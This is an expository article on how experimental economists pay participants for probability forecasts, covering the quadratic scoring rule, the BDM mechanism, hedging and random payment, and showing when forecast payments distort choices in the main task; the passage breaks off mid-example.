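# Paying for probability forecasts without changing the decisions they are about

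## Belief questions and the rules that pay for answers

Belief elicitation means asking people what probabilities or expected values they have in mind. Economists do it because choices alone often don't reveal beliefs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both with nothing. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) point out in *A Penny for Your Thoughts* that a generous offer may come from kindness or from fear that the other player will refuse a mean one. Asking proposers how likely they think a refusal is helps to tell the two motives apart. Experimenters usually pay for the answer so that people answer carefully and truthfully, but the payment can also change the choice that the answer is about.

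In a common design for quiz experiments, a participant earns $10 for picking the correct answer from four options. The participant then estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and is also paid for the accuracy of the estimate. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026), which develops a general theory of such pairs of questions, cites a 2014 experiment by Coffman that used this design throughout a multiple-choice test.

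The quiz question is the main task, meaning the choice, test or game whose outcome the second question is about. The second question is the belief question, a request for a probability or an expected value made alongside the main task. The state is the fact the participant doesn't know, which here is which of the four answers is correct. The state and the participant's choice together determine the payoff. The event in the belief question also depends on the choice, since "my answer is right" means "B is correct" only for someone who picked B.

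A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a truthful report gives the highest expected reward. A report is truthful if it matches the person's own belief, so someone who is 90 percent sure of a false answer and says 90 percent has reported truthfully. A flat fee for answering meets this condition trivially because every report earns the same, so theorists usually also require every other report to have a lower expected reward than the truthful one.

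The obvious way to pay for accuracy fails this test. Suppose the participant reports a probability r and receives r dollars if the answer is right and 1 − r dollars if it is wrong. Someone with a belief of 0.6 expects 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r dollars, which is largest at r = 1. Healy (2026) shows in *ExpEcon Methods* that under this linear rule, anyone whose belief is above one half should report 1 and anyone whose belief is below it should report 0.

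### The quadratic scoring rule

Squaring the error repairs the problem. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The quadratic scoring rule pays

1 − (r − x)²

as a fraction of some maximum reward. A report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if the answer turns out right and 0.51 if it turns out wrong.

Now let q be what the participant actually believes. The expected reward from reporting r is

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²] = 1 − q + q² − (r − q)².

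The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = q and lowers expected pay otherwise, so only reporting the true belief q maximises expected pay. A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays for a stated probability according to what happens, and under which reporting the true belief maximises expected pay. The quadratic rule is the most familiar, and the logarithmic and spherical rules are also proper but use different formulas.

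The derivation also shows that reporting a probability ten percentage points away from one's true belief lowers the expected payment by 0.01 of the maximum reward, or 20 cents out of $20. That is a small loss, but Schlag and colleagues prove that no other proper rule with the same range of payments has incentives at least as strong as the quadratic rule's at every belief.

### The BDM mechanism

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism elicits the same number through a trade. It defines a belief of 0.6 in an event as indifference between receiving $20 if the event happens and holding a lottery ticket with a 60 percent chance of paying $20. The mechanism has three steps for finding that point of indifference.

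1. The participant reports a probability r.
2. The experimenter draws a number z between 0 and 1, each value being equally likely.
3. If r ≥ z, the participant wins the prize if the event happens. If r < z, the participant wins the same prize with probability z, whatever becomes of the event.

Suppose the participant thinks the answer has a 40 percent chance of being right but reports 60. If z is 0.5, the participant gets the bet, with a 40 percent chance of the prize, instead of a lottery with a 50 percent chance. If the participant reports 20 and z is 0.3, they get a lottery with a 30 percent chance instead of the bet. Misreporting makes no difference when z falls outside the gap between report and belief, so it can lower the participant's chance of the prize but never raise it.

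Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, turns this into a list of 100 choices. In row 1 the participant chooses between "$20 if the event occurs" and a 1 percent chance of $20, in row 2 between the same bet and a 2 percent chance, and so on up to 100 percent. The participant names the row at which to switch from the bet to the lottery, and the experimenter draws one row and pays according to the participant's choice in that row. Naming a false switching point leaves the participant with the less attractive option in some rows and gains them nothing in the others.

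The expected reward is easy to write down. The participant keeps the bet with probability r, and the bet wins with probability q. With probability 1 − r the lottery takes over, and its odds then average (1 + r)/2. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, give the sum in this form:

qr + (1 − r)(1 + r)/2 = (1 + q²)/2 − (r − q)²/2.

As before, only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. For the same prize, this rule penalizes a given error half as much as the quadratic rule does.

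### A fixed bonus for a correct guess

Many experimenters skip the formulas and pay a bonus for a correct guess, which is about as easy to explain as a payment can be. In a 2013 study that Pęski and Stewart cite, Burks and colleagues asked people to guess which fifth of the group their test performance fell in and paid them if they were right.

A bonus for a correct guess reveals only the mode, the outcome the person thinks most likely, and not how likely they think it is. In the quiz, a participant who is 51 percent sure of the answer and one who is 99 percent sure should both guess "right". With more than two outcomes, the best guess can be far from the expected value. Suppose someone who has taken a ten-question test gives a score of 8 a 30 percent chance, scores of 4 and 5 a 25 percent chance each, and a score of 6 the remaining 20 percent. The guess most likely to win the bonus is 8,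 although the expected score is 5.85.

Schlag and colleagues note that the bonus has the advantage of working whatever the person's attitude to risk, because the person either gets the single prize or doesn't. It is a good rule for a researcher who only wants to know which outcome the person thinks is most likely, but it doesn't show what probability the person gives that outcome.

### What an honest answer earns

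Setting r = q in the two formulas gives the expected reward of a person who reports truthfully, which is 1 − q + q² under the quadratic rule and (1 + q²)/2 under the BDM mechanism.

| Belief q | Quadratic rule, 1 − q + q² | BDM mechanism, (1 + q²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The quadratic column is a valley with its floor at 0.5. A person who is certain of being wrong expects as much as a person who is certain of being right, and the one who has no idea expects least. The BDM column climbs all the way. (The bonus, for a guess of "right" or "wrong", gives a valley too: an honest guesser wins it with whichever is larger, q or 1 − q.)

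The reason is clearer from the payments for each outcome. Someone who reports 0.4 under the quadratic rule gets 0.64 if the answer is right and 0.84 if it is wrong, and so earns more by failing. Under the BDM mechanism, the same report is worth 0.82 if the answer is right and 0.42 if it is wrong, averaging over the draw of z. Healy shows that the BDM mechanism is itself a scoring rule that pays half the quadratic payment, plus half the prize if the event happens. The half-prize doesn't depend on the report, so it makes a high q more valuable without changing which report is best.

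This is an instance of a general fact about proper scoring rules, due to Savage and Schervish. On a graph of expected reward against q, an honest person's reward traces a curve, and each possible report is a straight line from its payment if the event doesn't happen to its payment if it does. The truth is the uniquely best report exactly when the curve is strictly convex, bending upward throughout, and each report's line is tangent to it at the matching belief. The curve can fall, rise, or fall and then rise, and honesty will still be the best report. Someone forecasting tomorrow's rain has no reason to care which shape the experimenter picked, because they can't change q, but the shape matters a great deal when people can influence q through what they do in the main task.

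Both rules also work for expected values. Let x be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a test score divided by the maximum score. The quadratic formula stays the same, and in the BDM mechanism the bet on the event becomes a ticket that wins with probability x. Under both rules, the best report is m, the expected value of x. An honest person still expects (1 + m²)/2 from the BDM mechanism, and expects 1 minus the variance of x from the quadratic rule. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their mean. For a yes-or-no event it is q(1 − q), which gives the formula in the table. So the quadratic rule pays most when a belief has little uncertainty, whether m is high or low.

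### Payment in chances

The quadratic derivation assumed that people care only about the average amount of money they receive, which isn't true of most people. A report of 0.5 pays 0.75 for sure, while a report of 0.9 pays 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't, so a cautious person has a reason to report a probability closer to 0.5. A standard way to model dislike of risk is to assume that a person values money by its square root. If such a person believes the event has a probability of 0.8, their best report under the quadratic rule is about 0.74.

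One proposed remedy for biased reports is to lower the payments. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in a 1971 paper that large payments make an expert think harder but also pull the reports away from the expert's real probabilities (passages reproduced in English in Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*). He hoped that small or even purely symbolic payments would be enough. Schlag and colleagues are less sure. They cite a proof by Armantier and Treich that small stakes reduce the bias only for some kinds of risk aversion and make it worse for others.

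The better remedy is to offer a fixed prize, say $20, and use the scoring rule to set the probability of winning it. The quadratic payment of 0.91 becomes a 91 percent chance of $20. Smith proposed paying in lottery tickets in 1961, and Hossain and Okui (2013) generalized the idea in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. In their method, the participant reports r, the experimenter observes x and then draws a number k uniformly between 0 and 1, and the participant wins the prize if the squared error (r − x)² is below k. If the participant reports 0.7 and the answer is right, the squared error is 0.09, and k exceeds that with probability 0.91.

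Attitudes to risk no longer matter because the participant either gets the prize or doesn't, and anyone who prefers getting it wants the highest possible chance of it. How much more a person would enjoy $20 than $10 is irrelevant, because nobody gets $10. The same argument holds if the consolation payment is above zero. The BDM mechanism already has this feature, since its bet and lottery share one prize.

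Some assumptions remain, though. When the quadratic rule rewards reports with chances of winning a prize, a person who believes 0.4 and reports 0.4 has a 64 percent chance of winning if the event happens and an 84 percent chance if it doesn't. The person has to combine these into an overall chance of 76 percent, treating their own belief exactly like the known odds of a lottery. Healy argues that the BDM mechanism in list form needs a weaker assumption, that people never choose something that is worse in some rows and better in none. In a 2020 note, he adds that if people also mentally combine the draw of the row and the lottery inside it into one set of overall odds, this assumption still implies expected utility, the standard theory in which people weigh the value of each outcome by its probability.

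Early experiments disagreed about whether lottery tickets really make people behave as if they were neutral to risk. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) found that tickets performed much worse than money. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui 2009), the working paper behind the binarized rule, reports the opposite result for probabilities. Participants had enough information to know the correct probability, and their reports came closer to it when the quadratic score set a chance of winning than when it set an amount of money. The two methods did equally well for expected values. Payment in chances has since become common in laboratories, even though many participants misread the formulas. The expected rewards in the table are best read as probabilities of winning the prize.

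### Where the rules come from

The quadratic rule comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where forecasters knew how to game the scoring systems then in use and sometimes predicted something other than what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wanted a system that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His score added up the squared errors over all categories, so for rain or no rain it ran from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. In his worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while forecasting a 30 percent chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42. Savage later called Brier's paper the earliest known reference to proper scoring rules, and set out their general theory in his own 1971 paper.

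Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published their procedure in 1964 to measure how much money a lottery is worth to a person. Replacing the random price with a random probability lets the procedure measure beliefs, and several people made this change independently. Schlag and colleagues trace it to Ducharme and Donnell in 1973, followed by Grether and others. Karni formalized it in 2009 in two versions, which Hao and Houser (2012) call "declarative" and "clock" in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*. In the declarative version, people state a number. The clock version works like an auction in which the odds of the lottery rise steadily and people drop out when the lottery has become as good as the bet. The origin of payment in chances is less clear, because Smith said he had adapted it from Savage's 1954 book, while Savage credited it to Smith.

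Scoring rules work only if forecasters have no private stake in the event, and Brier's forecasters had no money at stake in whether it rained. Hossain and Okui warn that their method fails when a person has such a stake. They cite a 1995 result by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can then recover the probability without complete knowledge of the person's utility function. A participant who has just answered a quiz question for $10 also has a stake in being right, unless the experimenter ensures that the quiz and the forecast never both pay out.

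## Paying for the task, the forecast or both

Experimenters who ask for a forecast usually pay for it on top of what the participant earns in the main task. A participant who dislikes risk can then hedge by using one paid part of the study to insure against a bad result in another. Hedging can distort the forecast, the choice in the main task, or both.

### Insuring a bet with a forecast

Suppose a participant holds a bet that pays $10 if it wins, and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. The experimenter asks how likely the bet is to win and pays up to $10 for the answer under the quadratic rule. The participant keeps the earnings from both the bet and the forecast.

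| Report | Total if the bet wins | Total if the bet loses | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $18.40 | $6.40 | $13.60 |
| 0.5 | $17.50 | $7.50 | $13.50 |
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Reporting 0.5 instead of the honest 0.6 is cheap insurance, because it costs 10 cents on average and adds $1.10 to the payment in the bad outcome. Reporting 0 guarantees $10. If the bet wins, it pays $10 and the forecast pays nothing. If the bet loses, the forecast was perfect and pays the full $10.

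How much insurance a person wants depends on how much they dislike risk. With square-root utility, the participant chooses the report r that maximises

0.6 √(10 + 10[1 − (1 − r)²]) + 0.4 √(10[1 − r²]).

The best report is about 0.50. If the experimenter pays only for the forecast, the first 10 drops out of the formula and the best report is about 0.58. So ordinary caution about the forecast lowers the report by two or three percentage points, and wanting to insure the bet lowers it by another eight.

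Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, worked out the direction of such biases for every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse person. A bonus paid if the event happens lowers the report. Under the quadratic rule, if the bonus is a fraction s of the largest forecast payment, risk-averse people who are unsure about the event report honestly only when their belief is (1 − s)/2. They report too high if their belief is below that value and too low if it is above. With a bonus half as large as the top forecast payment, the value is 25 percent. In the $10 example it is zero, so every risk-averse participant who isn't certain of the outcome reports too low.

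### When the choice moves too

In the earlier example, the participant already held the bet. A participant who still has a choice to make can use that choice as insurance and forecast honestly. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues illustrate this in *Belief elicitation in experiments* (2010) with a game in which two players each pick A or B and earn a sum x if they match. Each player also earns x for correctly guessing the other's pick. Someone who thinks the partner will probably pick A can pick A and guess A, which earns either 2x or nothing. Picking A and guessing B earns x for certain, and so does picking B and guessing A. A player with square-root utility prefers the certain x if the chance of A is below about 71 percent. If they secure it by picking B and guessing A, they report their belief honestly but make a choice they would not have made in the game alone.

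Paying for both the task and the forecast can change people's choices even without any hedging, because they have more money. Someone with square-root utility values a 60 percent chance of $10 the same as a sure $3.60, so they should prefer a sure $5 to the bet. If they are also paid up to $10 for forecasting whether the bet would win, whichever option they take, they should choose the bet instead. A gift of $7.60, which is what an honest forecaster expects to earn here, would have about the same effect.

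A paid forecast can make a risk-averse person accept a bet that loses money on average, which no gift could do. Suppose the participant has $5 and may stake any part of it at three to one, so that a $1 stake brings a $3 profit if the event happens. They think the event has a 23 percent chance, so each dollar staked loses 8 cents on average, and without a forecast they should stake nothing. If they have square-root utility and can also earn up to $10 for a forecast, their best plan is to stake about 57 cents and report 25 percent. That report earns $4.38 if the event happens and $9.38 if it doesn't, so the bet makes money when the forecast pays less.

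The forecast in this example also carries very little information. The best report is 25 percent for every belief between about 21 and 35 percent, because the participant responds to a change in belief by changing the stake rather than the report. Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs*, the working paper behind the 2013 article, that any risk-averse person who can bet on the event they are forecasting has a range of beliefs for which the best report stays the same, under all the usual scoring rules.

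### Evidence from two games

Blanco and colleagues also tested whether people hedge. They ran nine treatments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In some treatments they paid students for both the game and the guess, and in others they paid for only one, chosen at random. People can hedge only if they are paid for both, so a difference between the groups would be a sign of hedging.

The London game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma. If the first player defects, both players earn 10 units. If the first player cooperates, the second can either cooperate, so that each earns 14, or defect, so that the first earns 7 and the second earns 17. A first player who cares only about their own average earnings should cooperate if the second player is at least 3/7 (about 43 percent) likely to do the same.

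Each of the ten people in a session first chose what to do as second player. They then guessed how many of the other nine had cooperated in that role, earning up to 15 units under the quadratic rule. Finally, they chose what to do as first player. Thirty participants were paid for both the choices and the guess, at 50 pence a unit. Another thirty were paid for only one of the two, at £1 a unit, which kept the average stakes the same. Earnings averaged £12.72.

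A first player who cooperates can hedge by guessing too low, since the guess then pays more if the others turn out to be selfish. This protection should also make more people willing to cooperate. Neither effect appeared. Sixteen of the thirty people paid for both parts cooperated as first players, compared with seventeen of the thirty paid for only one. The cooperators' average guess was 6.13 when paid for both and 6.18 when paid for one. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, but eight of the thirty who could have hedged said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk in the guess itself.

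With groups of thirty, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and under the usual models of risk aversion, hedging was worthwhile in this game only for a narrow range of beliefs. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the study, presented the task as a financial decision to make the opportunity to hedge more obvious. Thirty-eight people decided whether to invest in one of nine imaginary stocks, each with a 51 percent chance of doing well, and guessed how many of the nine would do well. The best guess was five, but an investor who wanted insurance should have guessed four. Of the 25 who invested, two guessed four and four guessed six. A guess of six provides no insurance, so the two guesses of four could easily have been mistakes as well.

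The 2008 version concluded that hedging wasn't a serious concern. Blanco and colleagues then ran the Copenhagen experiment, in which they made hedging as easy to see as they could. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if they chose the same letter. If they chose different letters, the one with X earned 16 units and the one with Y earned 14. Each player also guessed the partner's letter and rated their certainty on a five-step scale. A guess made with full certainty paid 15 units if right and nothing if wrong, while the most tentative guess paid 7 if right and 4 if wrong. This linear formula encourages extreme guesses, but the team cared more about detecting hedging than measuring beliefs.

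With both parts paid and guesses made with full certainty, a player's total was as follows.

| Own choice and guess | Partner chooses X | Partner chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Choose X, guess X | 15 | 16 |
| Choose X, guess Y | 0 | 31 |
| Choose Y, guess X | 29 | 0 |
| Choose Y, guess Y | 14 | 15 |

A unit was worth 7 Danish kroner, a little over a dollar. Players could guarantee themselves about $18 by choosing X and guessing X, or risk getting nothing for a chance at up to $36.

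Of the 40 people paid for both parts, 13 (33 percent) chose an insured combination with full certainty, compared with 12 of the 74 (16 percent) paid for only one part. The difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on another). The questionnaires are more convincing, because 15 of the 40 explained how the hedge worked, compared with two of the 74. Those 15 included 11 of the 13 who chose an insured combination. One participant called the guess "a kind of insurance of the decision task" but declined it because the gamble could pay more.

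Others turned down the hedge for a reason the researchers hadn't expected. They thought their partners would obviously hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and predicted X with full certainty, hoping for 29 units. The opportunity to hedge still determined what these players did. It pushed them towards Y and the hedgers towards X, so the two effects could cancel out, and an experimenter who looked only at how many people chose each letter might not notice a problem.

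Two further treatments suggest that people need to notice a hedge before they use it. When players could guess only X or Y, with no scale of certainty, people paid for both parts made almost the same choices as people paid for one. Some still described the hedge in the questionnaire, but their guesses looked random. When the researchers added a safe option to the guess, hedging nearly disappeared. Many people took the safe option even though the hedge would have paid them more, apparently because they stopped looking once they found an easy way to avoid risk. Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem mainly when the incentive is strong and the opportunity is easy to see. The London result supports this for typical experiments of that size, though it can't rule out a small bias.

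### Evidence from dice

In a game, nobody knows the true probability of the partner's choice, so the researcher can't directly measure how far a report is from it. Armantier and Treich avoided this by asking about dice. In June 2009 they showed 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, 30 possible results from the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3 to 90 percent. The students picked from a table of payments that followed the quadratic rule, and each pick corresponded to a reported probability. The top payment was 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9.

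Students with nothing else at stake reported probabilities that were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, as expected of risk-averse people. This bias grew when the payments were ten times as large, with a top payment slightly above a new graduate's average monthly salary. Students who received a flat fee and only imagined the large payments gave less biased but noisier reports.

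Other groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. They reported lower probabilities for likely events than the students without a bonus did, and the larger bonus lowered the reports further. Reports for the least likely events did not obviously differ. The effect was in the direction the theory implied, but smaller than Armantier and Treich had calculated.

Two more groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event, at odds that doubled or quadrupled the stake. These students bet heavily on likely events but reported lower probabilities for them than students who had no bet, as people do when they use the forecast as insurance. The reports never became completely flat, though, and students also bet on very unlikely events, which the theory doesn't explain.

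So hedging was less conspicuous here than in Copenhagen, but the stakes were much larger relative to local incomes. Armantier and Treich are most worried about forecasts outside the laboratory. An employee who forecasts a product's sales may have far more at stake in those sales than in the forecast, and the researcher usually can't correct for this because they don't know how much.

### Paying for one part at random

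Some precautions reduce hedging without removing it. An experimenter can pay very little for the forecast, though people may then give it little thought. Asking about the whole group or a different partner, instead of the participant's own partner, weakens the link between the two payments. But a participant who believes that everyone in the room behaves alike can still use a guess about one partner to hedge a choice whose payoff depends on another.

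Random payment goes further by paying for only one part of the study, either the main task or the belief question, chosen at random. The participant never receives both payments, so a good forecast can't make up for a lost bet. In the $10 example, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay for the bet or the forecast brings the best report back to about 0.58. Because each part counts only half the time, Blanco and colleagues doubled the value of a unit to keep the incentives as strong as before.

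The gap between 0.58 and 0.60 remains because the forecast still pays in amounts of money. Payment in chances closes it. Let both parts offer chances of winning the same $10 prize. The bet wins it with probability 0.6, and an honest forecast wins it with probability 0.76, so a participant who reports r has an overall chance of

½(0.6) + ½[0.76 − (r − 0.6)²] = 0.68 − ½(r − 0.6)².

This is largest at r = 0.6, whatever the participant's attitude to risk.

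Paying in chances of a prize doesn't work without the coin toss. If the bet and the forecast each offer their own $10 prize, the participant can end up with $0, $10 or $20, and attitudes to risk matter again. A cautious person values a second $10 less than the first, so they want the forecast prize most if the bet loses. With square-root utility, their best report is about 0.38, further from the truth than the 0.50 they would report if the forecast paid in money.

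Armantier and Treich point out that payment in chances also has a drawback. If the main task is meant to study how people choose among risks, an experimenter may not want to remove the effect of risk aversion from it.

### What random payment assumes

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed in 2018 that random payment is incentive-compatible only if people satisfy monotonicity, meaning that they never choose a plan that is worse in some outcomes of the draw and better in none. The list version of the BDM mechanism relies on the same assumption.

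Random payment then works for the same reason as the list: a false answer can hurt but never help the participant if the draw selects that part, and it makes no difference otherwise. The three economists also proved a converse, which Healy summarizes in *Incentive Compatible Experiments*. If researchers assume only monotonicity about how people rank plans, random payment is essentially the only incentive-compatible way to pay for several decisions.

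Paying for every decision requires a different assumption, that a person's favourite items from each decision also make up their favourite bundle. This fails when items are worth more together than separately. Someone who prefers an apple to a left shoe and a banana to a right shoe may still choose both shoes, because a pair is worth more to them than two pieces of fruit. In a financial example from an Ohio State University article about this research, a person who hates risk may pick a risky stock over a safe treasury bill every time, since a portfolio of many stocks can be fairly safe. Hedging with a forecast works in the same way. Even so, 56 percent of the studies in a 2011 survey that Healy cites paid for every decision, and only 25 percent paid for one chosen at random.

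People's choices don't always satisfy monotonicity. Brown and Healy showed participants a list of choices between a safer and a riskier option. In row 14, 52 percent took the riskier option when one row picked at random would count, compared with 70 percent when participants saw the same list but knew that only row 14 would count. Monotonicity rules out such a difference. The difference almost disappeared (59 against 56 percent) when the researchers put each row on its own screen and shuffled the order. Healy therefore recommends separating decisions on the screen, though this is awkward with a BDM list of 100 rows.

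### Hedging across the draw

People who dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, can use the random draw itself to hedge. Blanco and colleagues found four such people among the 74 in Copenhagen whom they paid for only one part, and six more in other treatments. These players understood the rules, yet chose X and guessed X. One of their two answers was certain to be right whatever the partner did, which gave them exactly a 50 percent chance of being paid. They preferred that to relying on their own uncertain idea of what the partner would do.

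This looks irrational to anyone who assigns a definite probability to the partner's choice. If the partner has a 60 percent chance of choosing Y, choosing X and guessing Y wins something 60 percent of the time. But a person who doesn't trust the 60 percent, and judges each plan by the worst odds it might have, will prefer the known 50 percent. Adding a paragraph to the instructions to explain that one part couldn't compensate for the other made no difference. Insured combinations accounted for 17 percent of choices with the paragraph and 15 percent without it, though many of these choices were confused or random.

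Researchers disagree about how common this behaviour is. Healy reports that Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) found that people do see the opportunity to hedge across the draw, while Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2019) found that they don't.

In an unfinished study, Healy and Stelnicki tested for hedging with two jars of red and blue balls, one with a known mix and one with an unknown mix. Participants chose a jar to bet on red, then chose again to bet on blue. A winning bet paid $2.00 on the known jar and $2.10 on the unknown one, and a random draw decided which bet counted. Choosing the unknown jar both times gives exactly a 50 percent chance of $2.10, because the draw is as likely to pick the winning colour as the losing one. About 15 percent of participants did this, but when asked for their chance of winning, only about 15 percent of that group, or roughly 2 percent of all participants, gave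 answers consistent with a deliberate hedge. Healy concludes that experimenters needn't worry much about hedging. That seems reasonable for jars, but people may be more tempted to hedge when they have to predict a stranger's behaviour in a game they will play only once.

### Forecasts about the participant's own choice

A more serious limit applies even to people who satisfy monotonicity. In the games and the dice experiment, participants forecast something their choice couldn't change, such as what a partner would do or how the dice would fall. In the quiz from the previous section, however, the chance of being right depends on the answer the participant has just picked.

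Azrieli, Chambers and Healy assume that each decision offers a fixed set of options, but in the quiz, the answer a participant picks determines which gambles the forecast can offer. Suppose the participant thinks answer B has a 60 percent chance of being right and is certain that D is wrong. With the quadratic rule and payment in chances, picking B and reporting honestly gives a 60 percent chance of the prize if the draw selects the quiz and 76 percent if it selects the forecast. For D, the chances are 0 and 100 percent. Neither answer is better in both cases, so monotonicity doesn't determine which one the participant should pick.

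The coin toss still prevents the participant from using one payment to insure the other. But the participant has a reason to consider the forecast when answering the quiz, and its strength depends on the scoring rule and how much the forecast can pay compared with the quiz.

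## Checking whether the belief payment rewards a worse choice

A payment for a forecast causes a distortion if it changes what is best to do in the main task. If people care only about their average earnings, anyone who knows the payment rules can look for a distortion with some simple arithmetic:

1. List everything the person could do in the main task, including things that would be pointless without the belief question, such as picking an answer they know is wrong.
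2. For each choice, multiply the expected main-task payoff by the chance that the main task counts for payment.
3. Work out what the person would honestly report after that choice, and multiply the expected reward for this report by the chance that the belief question counts.
4. Add the two amounts for each choice, and see whether the ranking differs from the one in step 2.

Step 3 assumes an incentive-compatible rule. For any other rule, the experimenter should use the reward from the best available report.

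The ranking depends on the person's beliefs, which the experimenter doesn't know. Pęski and Stewart count a payment as free of distortion only if the best choices stay the same for every belief the person might have. So a single belief that changes the best choice proves a distortion, but ruling out distortion takes algebra or a search through many beliefs. A good first case to try is someone who is unsure which answer is right but certain that a particular one is wrong.

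### A deliberately wrong answer

Suppose a quiz question has four possible answers, A to D, and a participant thinks the probabilities that each is correct are 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0. A correct answer wins $1. The forecast can win $5, with the chance of winning set by the quadratic rule. A coin toss decides whether the quiz answer or the forecast counts for payment.

If the participant picks A, the quiz is worth ½ × 0.40 × $1 = $0.20. An honest forecast of 40 percent has a 0.76 chance of winning, so it adds ½ × 0.76 × $5 = $1.90, for a total of $2.10. If the participant picks D, the quiz is worth nothing, but a forecast of 0 percent is certain to win, which adds ½ × $5 = $2.50. Deliberately picking a wrong answer therefore pays 40 cents more than trying to answer correctly.

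The table gives the same totals for every answer, along with two alternatives to the $5 quadratic rule.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Quadratic rule, $5 prize | BDM mechanism, $5 prize | Quadratic rule, $1 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | $2.10 | $1.65 | $0.58 |
| B | 0.35 | $2.11 | $1.58 | $0.56 |
| C | 0.25 | $2.16 | $1.45 | $0.53 |
| D | 0 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $0.50 |

The $5 quadratic rule reverses the ranking, so the less likely an answer is to be right, the more it pays to pick it. Picking D can pay more than picking A even if the participant isn't certain that D is wrong. If the four chances were 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, D would be worth about $2.33, against $2.10 for A.

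A risk-averse person may still be tempted to choose D. For example, someone who values money by its square root would also prefer D here, even though the $5 prize is worth only about 2.2 times as much to them as the $1 prize.

This distortion would be hard to spot in the forecasts. A participant who picks D, reports 0 percent and is wrong has made a perfect forecast. The researcher would see someone who knew nothing about the question and was aware of it, even though the participant had a reasonable idea of the answer.

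Under the BDM mechanism, A is the best choice and D the worst. An honest forecaster's expected reward rises with the chance of being right, so the quiz and the forecast both reward choosing the answer most likely to be right. Pęski and Stewart make this argument for multiple-choice questions with a fixed reward, and it holds however large the forecast prize is. It depends on the quiz and the forecast rewarding the same thing, which they may not do if, for example, the forecast is about passing a score threshold.

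### How large the forecast prize can be

The last column of the table shows that the quadratic rule can also be safe if the forecast prize is small enough. To find the limit, let w be the quiz prize times the chance that the quiz counts, and let v be the forecast prize times the chance that the forecast counts. In the example with the $5 prize, w is $0.50 and v is $2.50. An answer with a chance q of being right is worth

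wq + v(1 − q + q²).

Now compare it with a less likely answer, whose chance of being right is p. The difference in value is

(q − p)[w − v(1 − p − q)].

The likelier answer is worth more as long as the square bracket is positive. Since p + q is above zero, v(1 − p − q) is always less than v, so the bracket is positive for every possible belief if

w ≥ v.

The quiz prize times its chance of being paid must be at least the forecast prize times its chance of being paid. Pęski and Stewart give the same inequality for a different question, where people forecast how much their score will improve between two halves of a test and are paid for the forecast through the BDM mechanism.

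If w is smaller than v, an answer that is certain to be wrong beats the participant's best answer whenever q is below 1 − w/v. With prizes of $1 and $5 and a fair coin, that limit is 0.8, so anyone less than 80 percent sure of their best answer does better picking one they know is wrong, if there is one.

The condition is slightly stricter than necessary for a short list of answers. If one of n answers is impossible, the most likely of the others has a chance of at least 1/(n − 1), so w only needs to be greater than v(n − 2)/(n − 1), which is two-thirds of v for four answers. In the example, the most likely answer would therefore still have the highest expected reward with any forecast prize below $1.50. With only two answers, the quadratic rule never distorts the choice, because a person who is 70 percent sure of one answer is 30 percent sure of the other, and an honest forecast has the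 same expected reward for both. If participants can type in any answer, their best guess may have only a tiny chance of being right, so the full condition w ≥ v applies.

An experimenter can meet the condition by changing the prizes or the odds of the draw. A $1 quiz prize and a $5 forecast prize meet it if the draw selects the quiz for payment five times out of six. But any such change weakens the incentive to forecast carefully. With a $1 forecast prize and a fair coin deciding which task is paid, a report ten percentage points off costs the participant half a cent on average.

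The same condition helps to explain why the BDM mechanism is safe. According to Healy's breakdown of its payments, a $5 BDM prize is equivalent to a $2.50 quadratic prize plus another $2.50 for a correct answer. With the original $1, a correct answer is worth $3.50, more than the $2.50 forecast prize. The BDM mechanism always adds as much to the quiz prize as it offers for the forecast, so the quiz prize can never be too small.

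A fixed bonus for correctly guessing "right" or "wrong" creates an even stronger temptation than the quadratic rule. With a $5 bonus, guessing "wrong" is worth $1.70 on average after picking A and $2.50 after picking D.

### A bonus for guessing one's rank

Niederle and Vesterlund (2007) used a fixed bonus of this kind in the well-known experiment reported in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?* They put 80 people in groups of two women and two men. Participants had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. They did this first for 50 cents per correct answer, and then in a tournament in which the best scorer in each group earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. In a third round they chose between the two kinds of pay, and 73 percent of the men but only 35 percent of the women chose the tournament. Finally, they chose whether to enter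 their first-round score in a tournament or keep the 50 cents per answer.

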